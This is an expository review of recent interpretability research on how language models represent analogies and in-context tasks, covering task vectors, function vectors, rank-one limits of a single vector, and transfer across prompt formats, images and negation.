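Psychologists proposed the parallelogram as a model of human analogies in 1973, long before word2vec. A 2020 study cast doubt on it by showing that simple similarity often predicted people's answers better. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. They asked 390 people to rate how well each answer preserved the relation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

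People rated the answers of five of the six models slightly higher than human answers, by 0.08 to 0.18 points on average. Most of the difference came from a long tail of weak human answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did better than people, and two did worse.

Liu and colleagues measured how well each answer completed a parallelogram among GloVe's static word vectors. The models' answers had a larger advantage in the ratings when they fitted the parallelogram better relative to the human answers. Similarity to the query word did not predict a higher rating, although it predicted which answers people and models gave overall better than the parallelogram did. As a further check, Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe vectors to form better parallelograms, using word pairs that did not appear in the test. The parallelogram rule's first choice then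 matched 9.8% of human answers, up from 4.8%, and 13.0% of the models' answers, up from 6.3%.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the same parallelograms in the hidden states of the four open models. In GloVe, a better parallelogram fit predicted higher ratings, with a standardised coefficient of 0.193. In the models' hidden states, the coefficients ranged from 0.033 to 0.094, and they were lower still when the words appeared inside the analogy. A model's answers can therefore fit a parallelogram in GloVe even if its hidden states don't form a clear one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram rule describes what makes an analogy good, not how a model finds it.

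The conclusion about the models' own states may be too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues used raw hidden states and combined the results over layers, which could hide a parallelogram that is clear in only some layers. States filtered for meaning, as in the work of Feucht and colleagues, might predict the ratings much better. The problems are also harder than capital-city analogies, because for pairs such as "joke" and "laughter" or "beggar" and "poverty", several answers are reasonable and a fixed offset is not very plausible.

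## How examples combine into one vector, and which mappings it cannot carry

A single vector at the last position can often replace ten examples in a prompt, so the model must combine the examples somewhere. How it combines them could limit which tasks one vector can represent. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts like one extra example, blended from those in the prompt. With the examples "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo", the blend would mix France and Japan on the left of the arrow, and Paris and Tokyo in the same proportions on the right.

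The paper's first version, from June 2025, called this the linear combination conjecture because the blend is a weighted sum. The ICLR 2026 version more loosely describes the task vector as a representative example distilled from the original examples. Both versions predict that a single vector will fail on some mappings.

### The conjecture in a simplified transformer

Dong and colleagues work with linear transformers, which have only attention layers and no softmax. Each task is a random matrix $W$, and each example is a random vector $x_i$ with its answer $y_i = Wx_i$. The prompt gives every example as three tokens ($x_i$, an arrow and $y_i$) and ends with a new query $x$ and an arrow.

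If each pair sat in a single token, the best prediction that one such layer could make would be

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. Every example contributes its answer, weighted by how similar its query is to the new one. With three tokens per example, the model has to assemble the pairs first:

1. The first layer joins $x_i$ and $y_i$, so that one position holds both.
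2. The same layer writes a weighted sum of the pairs into the arrow token, which then holds $\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and $\bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$.
3. The later layers treat every position that holds a pair as an example, including the arrow.

If a researcher copies the arrow's state into a prompt that contains only a query and an arrow, the later layers receive one position that resembles a pair. The model then predicts as if the prompt contained the single example $\bar{x} \to \bar{y}$.

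The proof shows that weights with this structure can bring the gradient of the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so training could settle there, but it does not show that training will. Dong and colleagues also trained models with up to three layers on vectors of four numbers. The task vectors they extracted performed about as well as one example in the prompt. They ran that test only on tasks that one example can represent, so it supports the equivalence but could not have revealed the limit.

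It is less clear why a model would store the sum at all, since the small models predicted equally well with and without arrow tokens. Dong and colleagues prove that the sum becomes useful if training randomly drops tokens, because the arrow then serves as a backup copy of the examples. Language models are not always trained this way, and the suggestion that position information and normalisation have a similar effect is speculative.

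The conjecture explains why early decoding of a task vector often gives plausible answers, such as a list of capitals. If half of the vector is a weighted sum of answers, the output matrix will give answers higher scores.

### Why one example cannot represent a two-way mapping

With only the blended example, the prediction becomes

$$\hat{y} = \eta\,\bar{y}\,(\bar{x} \cdot x) = \eta\,(\bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top})\,x$$

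The matrix $\bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top}$ has rank one, so every output is a scalar multiple of $\bar{y}$, and the query determines only the scalar. Keeping $N$ examples separate gives a sum of $N$ such matrices, which can have rank up to $N$.

A small case shows what the blending loses. Let "a" be the vector (1, 0) and "A" the vector (0, 1), and let the task be to switch the case of a letter. The prompt contains both directions, "a → A" and "A → a". Kept separate, the two examples add up to

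$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which turns each letter into the other. If the model averages the examples first, both $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are (½, ½), and the matrix is

$$\bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\[2pt]\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

For either query, "a" or "A", the output is (¼, ¼), halfway between the two. This would identify the letter but not its case. Putting all the weight on "a → A" doesn't help, because the query "A" then gives (0, 0).

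Whatever its weights, a rank-one matrix can swap two word vectors $x$ and $y$ only if $y = x$, which is copying, or $y = -x$, which is negation. Any rank-one matrix has the form $pq^{\top}$, so its outputs are all multiples of $p$. If it sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both vectors are multiples of $p$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$, which must equal 1, so $c$ is either 1 or $-1$.

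### Two-way mappings in Llama

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction in Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt, patching the state at the last arrow as Hendel and colleagues did. In the two-way version of a task, the examples run in both directions, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", and the model must infer the direction from the query. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy with examples in the prompt, then the accuracy with the task vector instead.

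| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English and French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| English and Italian | 84 / 78 | 82 / 74 | 70 / 47 |
| English and Spanish | 92 / 88 | 89 / 75 | 64 / 43 |
| "go" and "going" | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| "go" and "went" | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
| "go" and "gone" | 82 / 82 | 94 / 65 | 55 / 33 |
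| Singular and plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83 / 73 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100 / 98 |

In the forward direction, the vector kept at least 89% of the accuracy the examples gave, but on the first eight two-way tasks it kept only 51 to 67%. The errors on letters also matched the toy case, since the model usually gave the right letter but not reliably the right capitalization. The letters are the cleanest comparison because most two-way tasks were hard even with the examples in the prompt.

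The rank-one argument correctly predicts the failures on two-way mappings, but it also rules out one-way mappings that succeeded in the same table. If every output lies on one line, the model could not turn both "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", or both Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing. Yet the vector capitalised letters with 91% accuracy. Llama must therefore be doing something other than multiplying the query by $\bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top}$. Presumably it learned to capitalise letters in pretraining, and the vector only has to select that ability.

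The failures may also come from the extraction method. The patched state comes from a prompt that ends in a dummy query. If that query is "D", the state at the arrow may already encode "give a lowercase letter", because the model needs to predict one next. Patching that state into a prompt with the query "f" would then produce "f" instead of "F". The dummy query and the real query would differ in case half the time, so accuracy would be about 50% whatever the rank of the mapping. Dong and colleagues could check this with their existing data by sorting the errors according to the case of the dummy letter.

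### Injecting several vectors

If one task vector is equivalent to one example, using several should remove the limit. Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama-13B on prompts containing one to four examples. They extracted a separate vector for each arrow in the prompt, using a different set of ten examples each time, and patched in all of them. They compared this with patching a single vector into the last arrow only.

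With one example in the prompt, accuracy on the two-way tasks was 44.8% without a vector, 60.4% with one vector and 61.8% with two. With four examples, it was 67.2% without a vector, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with five. The extra vectors added 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points in Llama-13B and less than one point in Pythia-12B. On most of these tests, results varied between trials by about as much as the gain.

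This only weakly supports the conjecture. In the linear model, two vectors can already represent the case switch, so the gain should have been large. Dong and colleagues explain that it was smaller because only the last arrow can collect information from the whole prompt, so a real model relies on it most.

The vectors may also be too similar to help. Each is an average over examples in both directions, and the sum of several nearly equal rank-one matrices is still close to rank one. Taking one vector from a prompt with only "a → A" examples and another from a prompt with only "A → a" examples would be more informative. In the toy case, these are the two matrices that sum to the switch.

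### Why antonyms survive

Antonyms are also a two-way mapping, and a single vector handled them almost as well as examples did. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the negation case, $y = -x$. This fits the suggestion that a single antonym vector would work in both directions if the sign flipped between the input and output spaces.

A rank-one matrix can negate vectors only along a single line, though. Suppose "big" is (1, 0), "small" is (−1, 0), "hot" is (0, 1) and "cold" is (0, −1). The rank-one matrix that swaps "big" and "small" sends both "hot" and "cold" to (0, 0). Reversing all four words requires minus the identity matrix, which has rank two here and a much higher rank for a full vocabulary of adjectives. Similarly, a rank-one matrix can copy one letter but not all 26.

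A simpler reconciliation is that the antonym task uses the same operation in both directions. "Give the opposite" applies to both "happy" and "sad", so a vector taken from a prompt that ends in "happy" would also work for "sad". In the other two-way tasks, the right operation depends on the query. The later layers would then perform the sign flip, or whatever else turns a word into its opposite, and the vector would only need to trigger it. If so, two-way tasks fail when they consist of two different operations, regardless of the mapping's rank.

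### Do rules and memorised pairs behave differently?

A follow-up on GPT-2 draws the boundary elsewhere. Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, takes the rank-one limit to apply to inflection in general and replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the query. A small network with 2.6 million weights receives the query's hidden state and a summary of ten examples, and outputs the vector to add halfway through the model. The network learned from nine tasks at once, while GPT-2 itself stayed fixed. For comparison, Jhingran trained one fixed vector per task, following *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. All the tests used word pairs that were absent from training. These are some of the results for GPT-2-large, in percent:

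| Task | One trained vector | Query-dependent vector | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past | 65 | 82 | 82 |
| Present to gerund | 57 | 83 | 82 |
| Past to present | 62 | 89 | 18 |
| Gerund to present | 82 | 89 | 66 |
| Singular to plural | 45 | 41 | 67 |
| Antonyms | 42 | 30 | 70 |

Letting the vector depend on the query helped on seven of the nine tasks. But Jhingran tested each direction as a separate task, so none of them tests the two-way case that Dong and colleagues found hard. The fixed vectors also did better than a strict rank-one limit allows. Vectors extracted from GPT-2's activations never scored above 10%, whereas a trained vector of the same size changed more than half of the present-tense verbs to the past tense. Much of the failure must therefore come from how the vectors were extracted.

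The network worked only for tasks it had trained on. When Jhingran left one task out of training, accuracy on that task was between 0 and 3%. When the network received the summary of the wrong task, accuracy was at most 6%. The summary evidently indicates which of the trained tasks to perform, but doesn't contain instructions for performing it.

Jhingran concludes that a vector can replace examples for productive rules, such as adding "-ing", but not for memorised pairs such as antonyms. This conclusion seems too broad. Countries and their capitals are also memorised pairs, and both Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues found that task vectors recover them well. GPT-2-large got 70% of antonyms right when given ten examples, so it had stored many of the pairs. Doubling the width and training time of a network trained only on antonyms raised its accuracy from 35% to 36%, so lack of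 capacity is an unlikely cause of the low accuracy. But the dataset had only 160 antonym pairs before Jhingran set some aside for testing, and more training pairs might have helped.

### What each example contributes to a function vector

The conjecture has two parts, that the examples add up and that the sum acts like an example. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* gives strong evidence for the addition. It studies function vectors, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, with further tests on other Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. To find what a single example contributes, the researchers blocked attention so that the last position could read only that example and the query. The function vector from this restricted run is $v_i$. They then approximated the function vector of the full prompt as

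$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ applies to the $i$th position in every prompt in a batch, so the fit could not adjust to individual words. With three to ten examples, the sum had an average cosine of at least 0.925 with the real function vector and explained at least 87.5% of the variance. When the researchers injected the sum into prompts without examples, it recovered most of the accuracy of the real vector. A smaller check with 20 examples on two tasks gave similar results.

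Attention heads already sum over positions, but it was less predictable that one weight per position would work across all heads and prompts.

The weights depend on what the examples show about the rule. In ordinary prompts, later examples tend to get more attention, as Dong and colleagues also observed. The researchers then mixed in ambiguous examples that fit more than one rule, such as "cut → cut", which fits both the past tense and copying. In prompts with ten past-tense examples, only three were unambiguous. When information could not pass between examples, these three got 32% of the attention that went to examples, barely above the 30% of an equal split. When information could pass from earlier examples to later ones, as it normally does, their share rose to 61%.

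Exchanging information could improve the function vector by changing how much attention each example gets or by changing the content that the heads take from each example. The researchers separated these two effects by combining the attention weights from one kind of run with the content from the other. Better attention weights gave the larger and more consistent improvement, while changes in content sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. In most of the ambiguous tasks, the other examples steered attention towards the clear ones, but for capitalisation the query mattered more.

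These results support a weighted sum, though probably not a sum of word pairs. In the linear model, an example counts for more when its query resembles the new one, so "France → Paris" should help more with Belgium than with Japan. The heads in Gemma instead give more weight to examples that make the task clear. If each example contributes a signal for "capital of", adding ten of them strengthens that signal rather than producing a blended example. Such a sum also has no rank-one limit, because the later layers can apply whatever operation it selects. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process, in which the answer word of each example acts as a local task vector and the model aggregates this information.

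### A subspace of 73 dimensions

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, start from tasks whose answer is a single number, $y = w \cdot x$. They assume that related tasks differ in only a few respects, so that

$$w = U\beta$$

where $U$ is a fixed matrix with $r$ columns and $\beta$ holds the $r$ numbers that identify the task. A model that learns such a task from examples has to estimate only $r$ numbers, even if $x$ has thousands. For a standard regression method, Tang and colleagues prove that the error in $\beta$ depends on $r$ and not on the length of $x$. A further error arises when the relevant directions are correlated with irrelevant ones. Since the answers are single numbers, one vector $w$ can hold the whole task, so the rank problem that Dong and colleagues describe doesn't come up.

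If language models work in a similar way, a small part of the hidden state should carry the task. Tang and colleagues looked for it in Llama-3-8B with 34 factual relations and 12 examples per prompt. At layer 30 of 32, they selected the 73 directions, out of 4,096, that varied most strongly with the targets of the task. They then ran each question with intact examples and with corrupted ones, for instance with shuffled answers, and patched only the selected part of the state:

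$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{corrupt}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupt}})$$

Here $P$ keeps the component in the 73 directions and removes the rest.

| Patch | Accuracy (%) | Share of the loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, corrupted examples | 40.0 | – |
| The other 4,023 directions | 40.0 | 0 |
| The 73 selected directions | 60.5 | 78.8 |
| Whole hidden state | 65.5 | 98.1 |
| None, intact examples | 66.0 | – |

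Inserting the selected component from a different relation made the model follow that relation in 58.8% of cases. Inserting the same number of random directions, or of directions chosen for an unrelated task, had almost no effect (2.3% and 3.3%, against 2.5% with no patch), so the effect is specific to the selected directions. Tang and colleagues saw the same general pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and on a translation task.

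It is much less certain that these directions hold the task rather than the answer. Both runs used the same question, and two layers before the end, the clean state very likely already encodes "Warsaw". Patching had almost no effect up to layer 14 and worked well only after layer 21, whereas Hendel and colleagues got their best results from intermediate layers. The number of directions also suggests that they hold the answer. If the targets had been only labels for the 34 relations, the method could have found at most 34 directions, so the other 39 must reflect something else, quite possibly the answers. Taking the component from a question about another country would settle this. If the model then answered "Warsaw" to a question about China, the subspace would hold the answer.

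The experiment also doesn't show whether one fixed vector would be enough, because the patched component differs for every query. Tang and colleagues provide better evidence for a simple sum. They tested eight relations with 50 different sets of examples each, and measured how far the examples moved the state within the subspace. The movements varied less between sets as the number of examples grew, with most of the decrease between one example and four and only a little more between four and ten. Averaging would produce roughly this pattern, since the spread of an average of independent estimates halves from one estimate to four and falls to about a third of the original at ten.

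### What a sum leaves out

Xiong and colleagues show more precisely what adding a vector cannot reproduce. In their equation $u = wu' + b$, $u'$ is a head's output without the examples. The examples shrink $u'$ by the factor $w$ and add up within the head to give $b$. A vector added to the residual stream can reproduce $b$ but not the shrinking, because $u'$ depends on the query.

In Qwen3-4B, they compared operators that acted at different positions:

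| Positions where the operator acts | Uppercasing (%) | Reversing a sequence (%) | Removing repeats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed words of the prompt only | 100 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Fixed words and the query | 100 | 18.0 | 2.3 |
| Fixed words and the generated answer | 100 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| All three | 100 | 39.1 | 17.2 |
| Eight examples instead | 100 | 43.8 | 24.2 |

For uppercasing, changes at the fixed words around the query, where a task vector is normally added, were enough. Reversing a sequence also required changes at the query and in the generated answer. A single vector at one position probably could not replace these additional changes, whatever its rank.

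School-level mathematics problems gave a different result. Eight examples raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 74.5% to 89.4%. The full operator reached 86.2% and a patched state 81.1%, while a function vector reached 73.2%, slightly below the accuracy without examples. When the operator acted only on the fixed words, scaling alone reached 79.8%, scaling and adding together reached 79.6%, and adding alone lowered accuracy to 34.9%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that both parts are necessary across all their tasks, but here adding did not improve on scaling alone. The model can already solve most of these problems without examples, so it may have had little to learn from their content.

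Simple averaging still worked well for combining sets of examples. With many examples in one prompt, almost all the attention goes to them, $w$ falls towards zero, and the operator becomes unreliable. Xiong and colleagues avoided this in Llama-3.1-8B by computing a separate operator for each batch of eight examples and averaging the operators. Accuracy never fell as they added examples. On the task of removing repeated items, the averaged operator from 64 examples was more accurate than the model with all 64 in its prompt.

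## Whether one vector works across prompt formats, images and negation

Researchers extract most task vectors from prompts that list words with their answers, and usually test them in the same format. A vector from "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo" could represent "capital of" or something narrower, such as "capital of, given as one English word after an arrow". To tell which, researchers have to test the vector in a different kind of prompt.

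### Other templates and ordinary sentences

In GPT-J, function vectors carried over to new prompt templates with some loss of accuracy. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other templates, with different words before the queries and answers and different marks between them. In prompts without examples, the function vector raised average accuracy over their six main tasks from 6.2% to 40.0%, compared with 57.5% in the original template. In prompts with shuffled examples, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2%, compared with 90.8% in the original template. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points in the prompts without examples.

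They also added the antonym vector at the end of unfinished English sentences. After "When I think of the word x, it usually means", GPT-J wrote the antonym of x 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it. Across five such sentences, accuracy ranged from 46.0% to 67.7% with the vector and never exceeded 2.7% without it. For one of them, "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the model still wrote the antonym in 52.7% of cases with the vector, so the vector can override a relation stated in the text. However, the scoring was lenient because it counted an antonym anywhere in the next five tokens, and they applied the vector at every new token.

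Nadaf ran a much larger test, with eight templates for each of 12 tasks in six models. The templates ranged from "The opposite of X is" to the code-like "antonym(X) =". In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moving a vector to another template lowered accuracy on capitals only from 66.5% to 63.2%. Accuracy fell most on English-to-Spanish translation, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Vectors transferred as well between styles of template as within one. But every template named its task, so again the vector may only have made the model answer promptly.

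Nadaf also measured the cosine similarity between vectors from different templates. After accounting for the task, this similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in transfer, so it appears to be a poor guide to whether one vector can replace another.

### Causal heads and format-invariant heads

All these tests changed the wording around the query but not the form of the answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed both in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They presented seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter.

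They ranked the attention heads of four models in two separate ways. One ranking used the causal score behind function vectors, averaged over all formats. The other ignored the model's answers and looked only at how similar a head's outputs were. For head $h$, they recorded the output $a_h$ at the last position of 1,050 prompts and computed

$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \rho\big(\cos(a_h(p_i), a_h(p_j)),\; s_{ij}\big)$$

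over all pairs of prompts $p_i$ and $p_j$. Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if both prompts show the same relation and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A head scores high if its outputs for two antonym prompts resemble each other more than its outputs for an antonym prompt and a plural prompt do, whatever the formats. Opiełka and colleagues call the summed output of the top heads a concept vector. (It has nothing to do with the concept transformation of Feucht and colleagues, which filters the meaning of single words.)

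The table shows how many heads the two rankings share. The last column shows the overlap expected if the rankings were unrelated, calculated from the number of heads in each model.

| Model | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

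The strongest heads in the two rankings are almost entirely different. But the top 100 heads overlap roughly three times as much as expected by chance in three of the models, and even more in Qwen 2.5 72B, so the two properties are related.

To compare how the vectors steer a model, Opiełka and colleagues mixed two tasks in one prompt. Three English antonym pairs came first, then two translations into French, then a query such as "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. They then added an antonym vector taken from one of the three formats. These tokens gained the most, in percentage points:

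| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" presumably begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". So the French function vector carried both the relation and the language, while the multiple-choice one mainly reproduced punctuation. This is a single query, but the averages show a similar pattern. Function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors changed less across formats.

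Concept vectors taken from English prompts made the models more likely to give the Spanish antonym when the prompt called for Spanish, so the language of the answer came from the prompt. However, the vectors had almost no effect in prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows, whereas a function vector can introduce a new one.

### Why a strong vector can be tied to its format

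A head gets a high causal score if its average output helps the model answer, even if that output differs between formats. The function vector also includes each head's whole output, so it contains signals such as "answer in French" as well as "give the opposite".

Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B were among the top ten in all three formats. Within multiple-choice prompts, their outputs clustered by relation. But for the same relation, the outputs from multiple-choice and open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that these heads do not represent the relation in any linear form shared by all formats.

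That conclusion does not follow from the angles alone. Suppose the first two coordinates of a vector encode the format and the third encodes the relation. Let the antonym vector be (3, 0, 1) for word pairs and (0, 3, 1) for multiple choice, and let the plural vector for word pairs be (3, 0, −1). The two antonym vectors have a cosine of only 0.1, while antonym and plural in the same format have a cosine of 0.8, because the format part is larger than the relation part. The third coordinate still identifies the relation in every format. Subtracting the average vector of each format before comparing would remove the format part.

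Their own patching results suggest that some part is shared across formats. When they patched head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into English word-pair prompts with spoiled examples, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. Patching in the opposite direction had almost no effect (0.02). In each of these tests, none of the five best heads was among the top five concept-vector heads.

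The multiple-choice vector may have promoted a bracket instead because the steering was so strong. Opiełka and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 in the steering tests, and a format signal that does little harm at its normal length could dominate at that scale.

Related work on vectors for single concepts also supports removing the average. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts across prompt formats. Ten shared directions accounted for 71 to 75% of the movement in the vectors when the format changed. If relation vectors change in the same way, a single correction per format would make many of them work across formats.

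Translation vectors also seem to have a general part. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) found that, in three multilingual models, function vectors taken from translating English into one language also improved the rank of correct translations into other languages. Opiełka and colleagues saw this as an unwanted side effect. In their work, vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French words almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. A vector from English-to-French examples may therefore encode translation more strongly than it encodes French as the target language.

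*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors from five languages pointed in very similar directions and also worked across languages. The transfer is better evidence than the similarity, because a shared prompt layout alone could make the vectors similar.

### Instructions instead of examples

People often ask for a capital by describing the task instead of giving examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the function vector method to such instructions. A larger model wrote instructions like "Map country names to their capitals" for about 50 tasks. The researchers averaged head outputs over the five best instructions for each task. To score the heads, they replaced the instruction with random tokens, Wikipedia passages or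 instructions for other tasks.

The resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They worked much better in models trained to follow instructions. In the OLMo 2 family, fine-tuning on sample responses and training on preferences improved the vectors, while the final reinforcement learning stage made little difference.

In the Llama models with 3 billion parameters, seven of the top 20 attention heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples. In those with 8 billion, four were. Chance would give fewer than one, though Davidson and colleagues emphasise how small the overlap is. Heads found with instructions were also fairly useful for building vectors from examples, usually more so than heads found with examples were for building vectors from instructions. Instructions and examples therefore seem to use partly overlapping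 mechanisms.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. The two may hold different information, but part of the gain came from a stronger intervention, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models.

### From text to images

The best evidence that one vector can work however a task is presented comes from models that process both text and images. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, recorded the hidden state after five text examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and patched it into a prompt containing only an image query. In Idefics2, this gave 51% accuracy over six tasks. Putting the text examples in front of the image gave 18%, and using image examples gave 43%.

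For capitals, the patched state scored 61%, compared with 11% for text examples in the prompt. On this task, image examples in the prompt did better, at 71%. Vectors from Mistral, the text-only model Idefics2 is based on, worked about as well as vectors from Idefics2. Vectors from written instructions matched those from five examples.

Perhaps a vector works better with new kinds of questions than with new kinds of answers, which would explain why these results seem to contradict those on multiple-choice questions. Luo and colleagues changed only how the model received the query and the task. The answer was still a short piece of text after the same marker. The one difficulty they mention with instructions also concerns the answer. An instruction rarely conveys whether the answer should start with a capital letter, so they ignored letter case when scoring that comparison.

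Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, studied relations that exist only in the picture. Each synthetic image showed six objects. The prompt named one, and the model had to name the object above, below, left or right of it. Only the examples or the vector indicated which relation to use. The object above a cup differs from picture to picture, so no offset from "cup" could give the answer, and the vector has to make the model use the image.

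Fu and colleagues extracted a function vector from ten heads for each relation. They also trained a copy of each vector on 1,000 images without changing the model. On pictures of ten new objects, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Four examples (%) | Extracted vector (%) | Trained vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3 | 23.3 | 72.2 |

Naming one of the other five objects at random would be right 20% of the time, so the extracted vectors helped very little here. The 72.2% for Qwen3-VL means that the model can find the right object when given a suitable vector for the relation. But that vector was trained, so the result doesn't show that the model forms such a vector from examples.

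Fu and colleagues also combined the four basic vectors to handle new relations such as "above and to the right". They weighted each vector according to how much it supported the right answer on a single solved picture. With this combination, Qwen3-VL scored 45.1% on new pictures, compared with 28.7% with four examples in the prompt.

In OpenFlamingo, vectors extracted from the synthetic pictures worked about as well on photographs as vectors extracted from photographs, but the model did poorly at the task on both kinds of image. Its vectors for the four directions were nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.96, so much of what transferred may have been a general signal to name a nearby object.

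### Negated sentences

Turning "old" into "young" requires only the word itself, but understanding "I do not call customer service often" also requires working out which words "not" applies to. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested whether task vectors can encode this kind of task in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, using sentences from reviews and ten examples per prompt.

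One task was to find the negation word. The best vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, counting only sentences that the model got right when given examples. Yanaka and Yamamoto take this as evidence of a faithful vector for the task, but a vector that only promotes "not" might score just as well. Always answering "not" would be right for 64.7% of all sentences, slightly more than either model managed with ten examples (62.0% and 64.3%). Reporting the results separately for "not", "no" and "n't" would show whether the vector does more than promote "not".

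The harder task was to identify the negation's scope, the words it affects. Depending on the format, the model had to copy these words out, put brackets around them or give only the last one, which is "often" in the example. With ten examples, Qwen3-4B scored 76.0%, 69.8% and 32.6% on these formats, and GPT-J scored 56.9%, 22.6% and 24.5%. The vectors recovered only 0 to 50% of the correct answers, and patched hidden states generally did better than function vectors.

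Long answers can't be the only problem, because function vectors in GPT-J also had little effect when the answer was just the last word. The models may lack a ready-made operation for finding the scope, which would leave a vector with nothing to select. For GPT-J, copying everything from the negation word onwards would have scored 55.7%, almost as much as the model scored when it had to copy out the scope.

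### What a fair transfer test must vary

Experiments need to vary the form of the answer independently of the relation. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tried to do this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by taking activations from examples such as "cat → CAT" and putting them into a prompt whose answers also ended in a full stop. The model always kept the full stop, which they interpret as evidence that it represents output templates instead of abstract tasks. But both prompts asked for capital letters, so the experiment could not show whether that operation had transferred. The receiving prompt should have asked for a different operation, such as lowercase letters.

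A researcher could extract vectors for the country-to-capital relation from English word pairs, French word pairs, multiple-choice questions and instructions, then insert each into prompts in all the other formats. The receiving prompts should never mention capitals, or the model could get the relation from the text. Country-to-currency vectors from the same formats would serve as a control, since they share the format but not the relation.

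Scoring should separate the relation from the form of the answer. If a vector from French prompts makes the model answer "Varsovie" for Poland, it has transferred both the country-to-capital relation and the language, so the answer should not be scored only as a failure to say "Warsaw". A vector can also fail in a new format just because it is too weak or, as with the bracket, perhaps too strong, so the test should try several layers and strengths, chosen using other countries.

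## Small models trained from scratch, and proofs that training yields the addition

Experiments on pretrained models can show that a task vector exists, but rarely why training produced it, because few researchers can retrain a large model on different data. Small transformers take so little compute that researchers can train them many times, and if the tasks are artificial, they know exactly what the data contain. Several groups have used such models to find out when task vectors form. One group also proved that, for a particular kind of data, training leads a model to add a task vector to the query word.

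### When small models form task vectors

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained GPT-2-style models with three layers and hidden states of 64 numbers. Each prompt in their main task has its own list of six weights, $w$, which the model is not shown. The examples pair random inputs $x$ with answers $y = w \cdot x$, and the model has to predict the answer for a new input. Each of the 76.8 million training prompts used freshly drawn weights, so the model could not memorise the tasks and had to infer $w$ from the examples.

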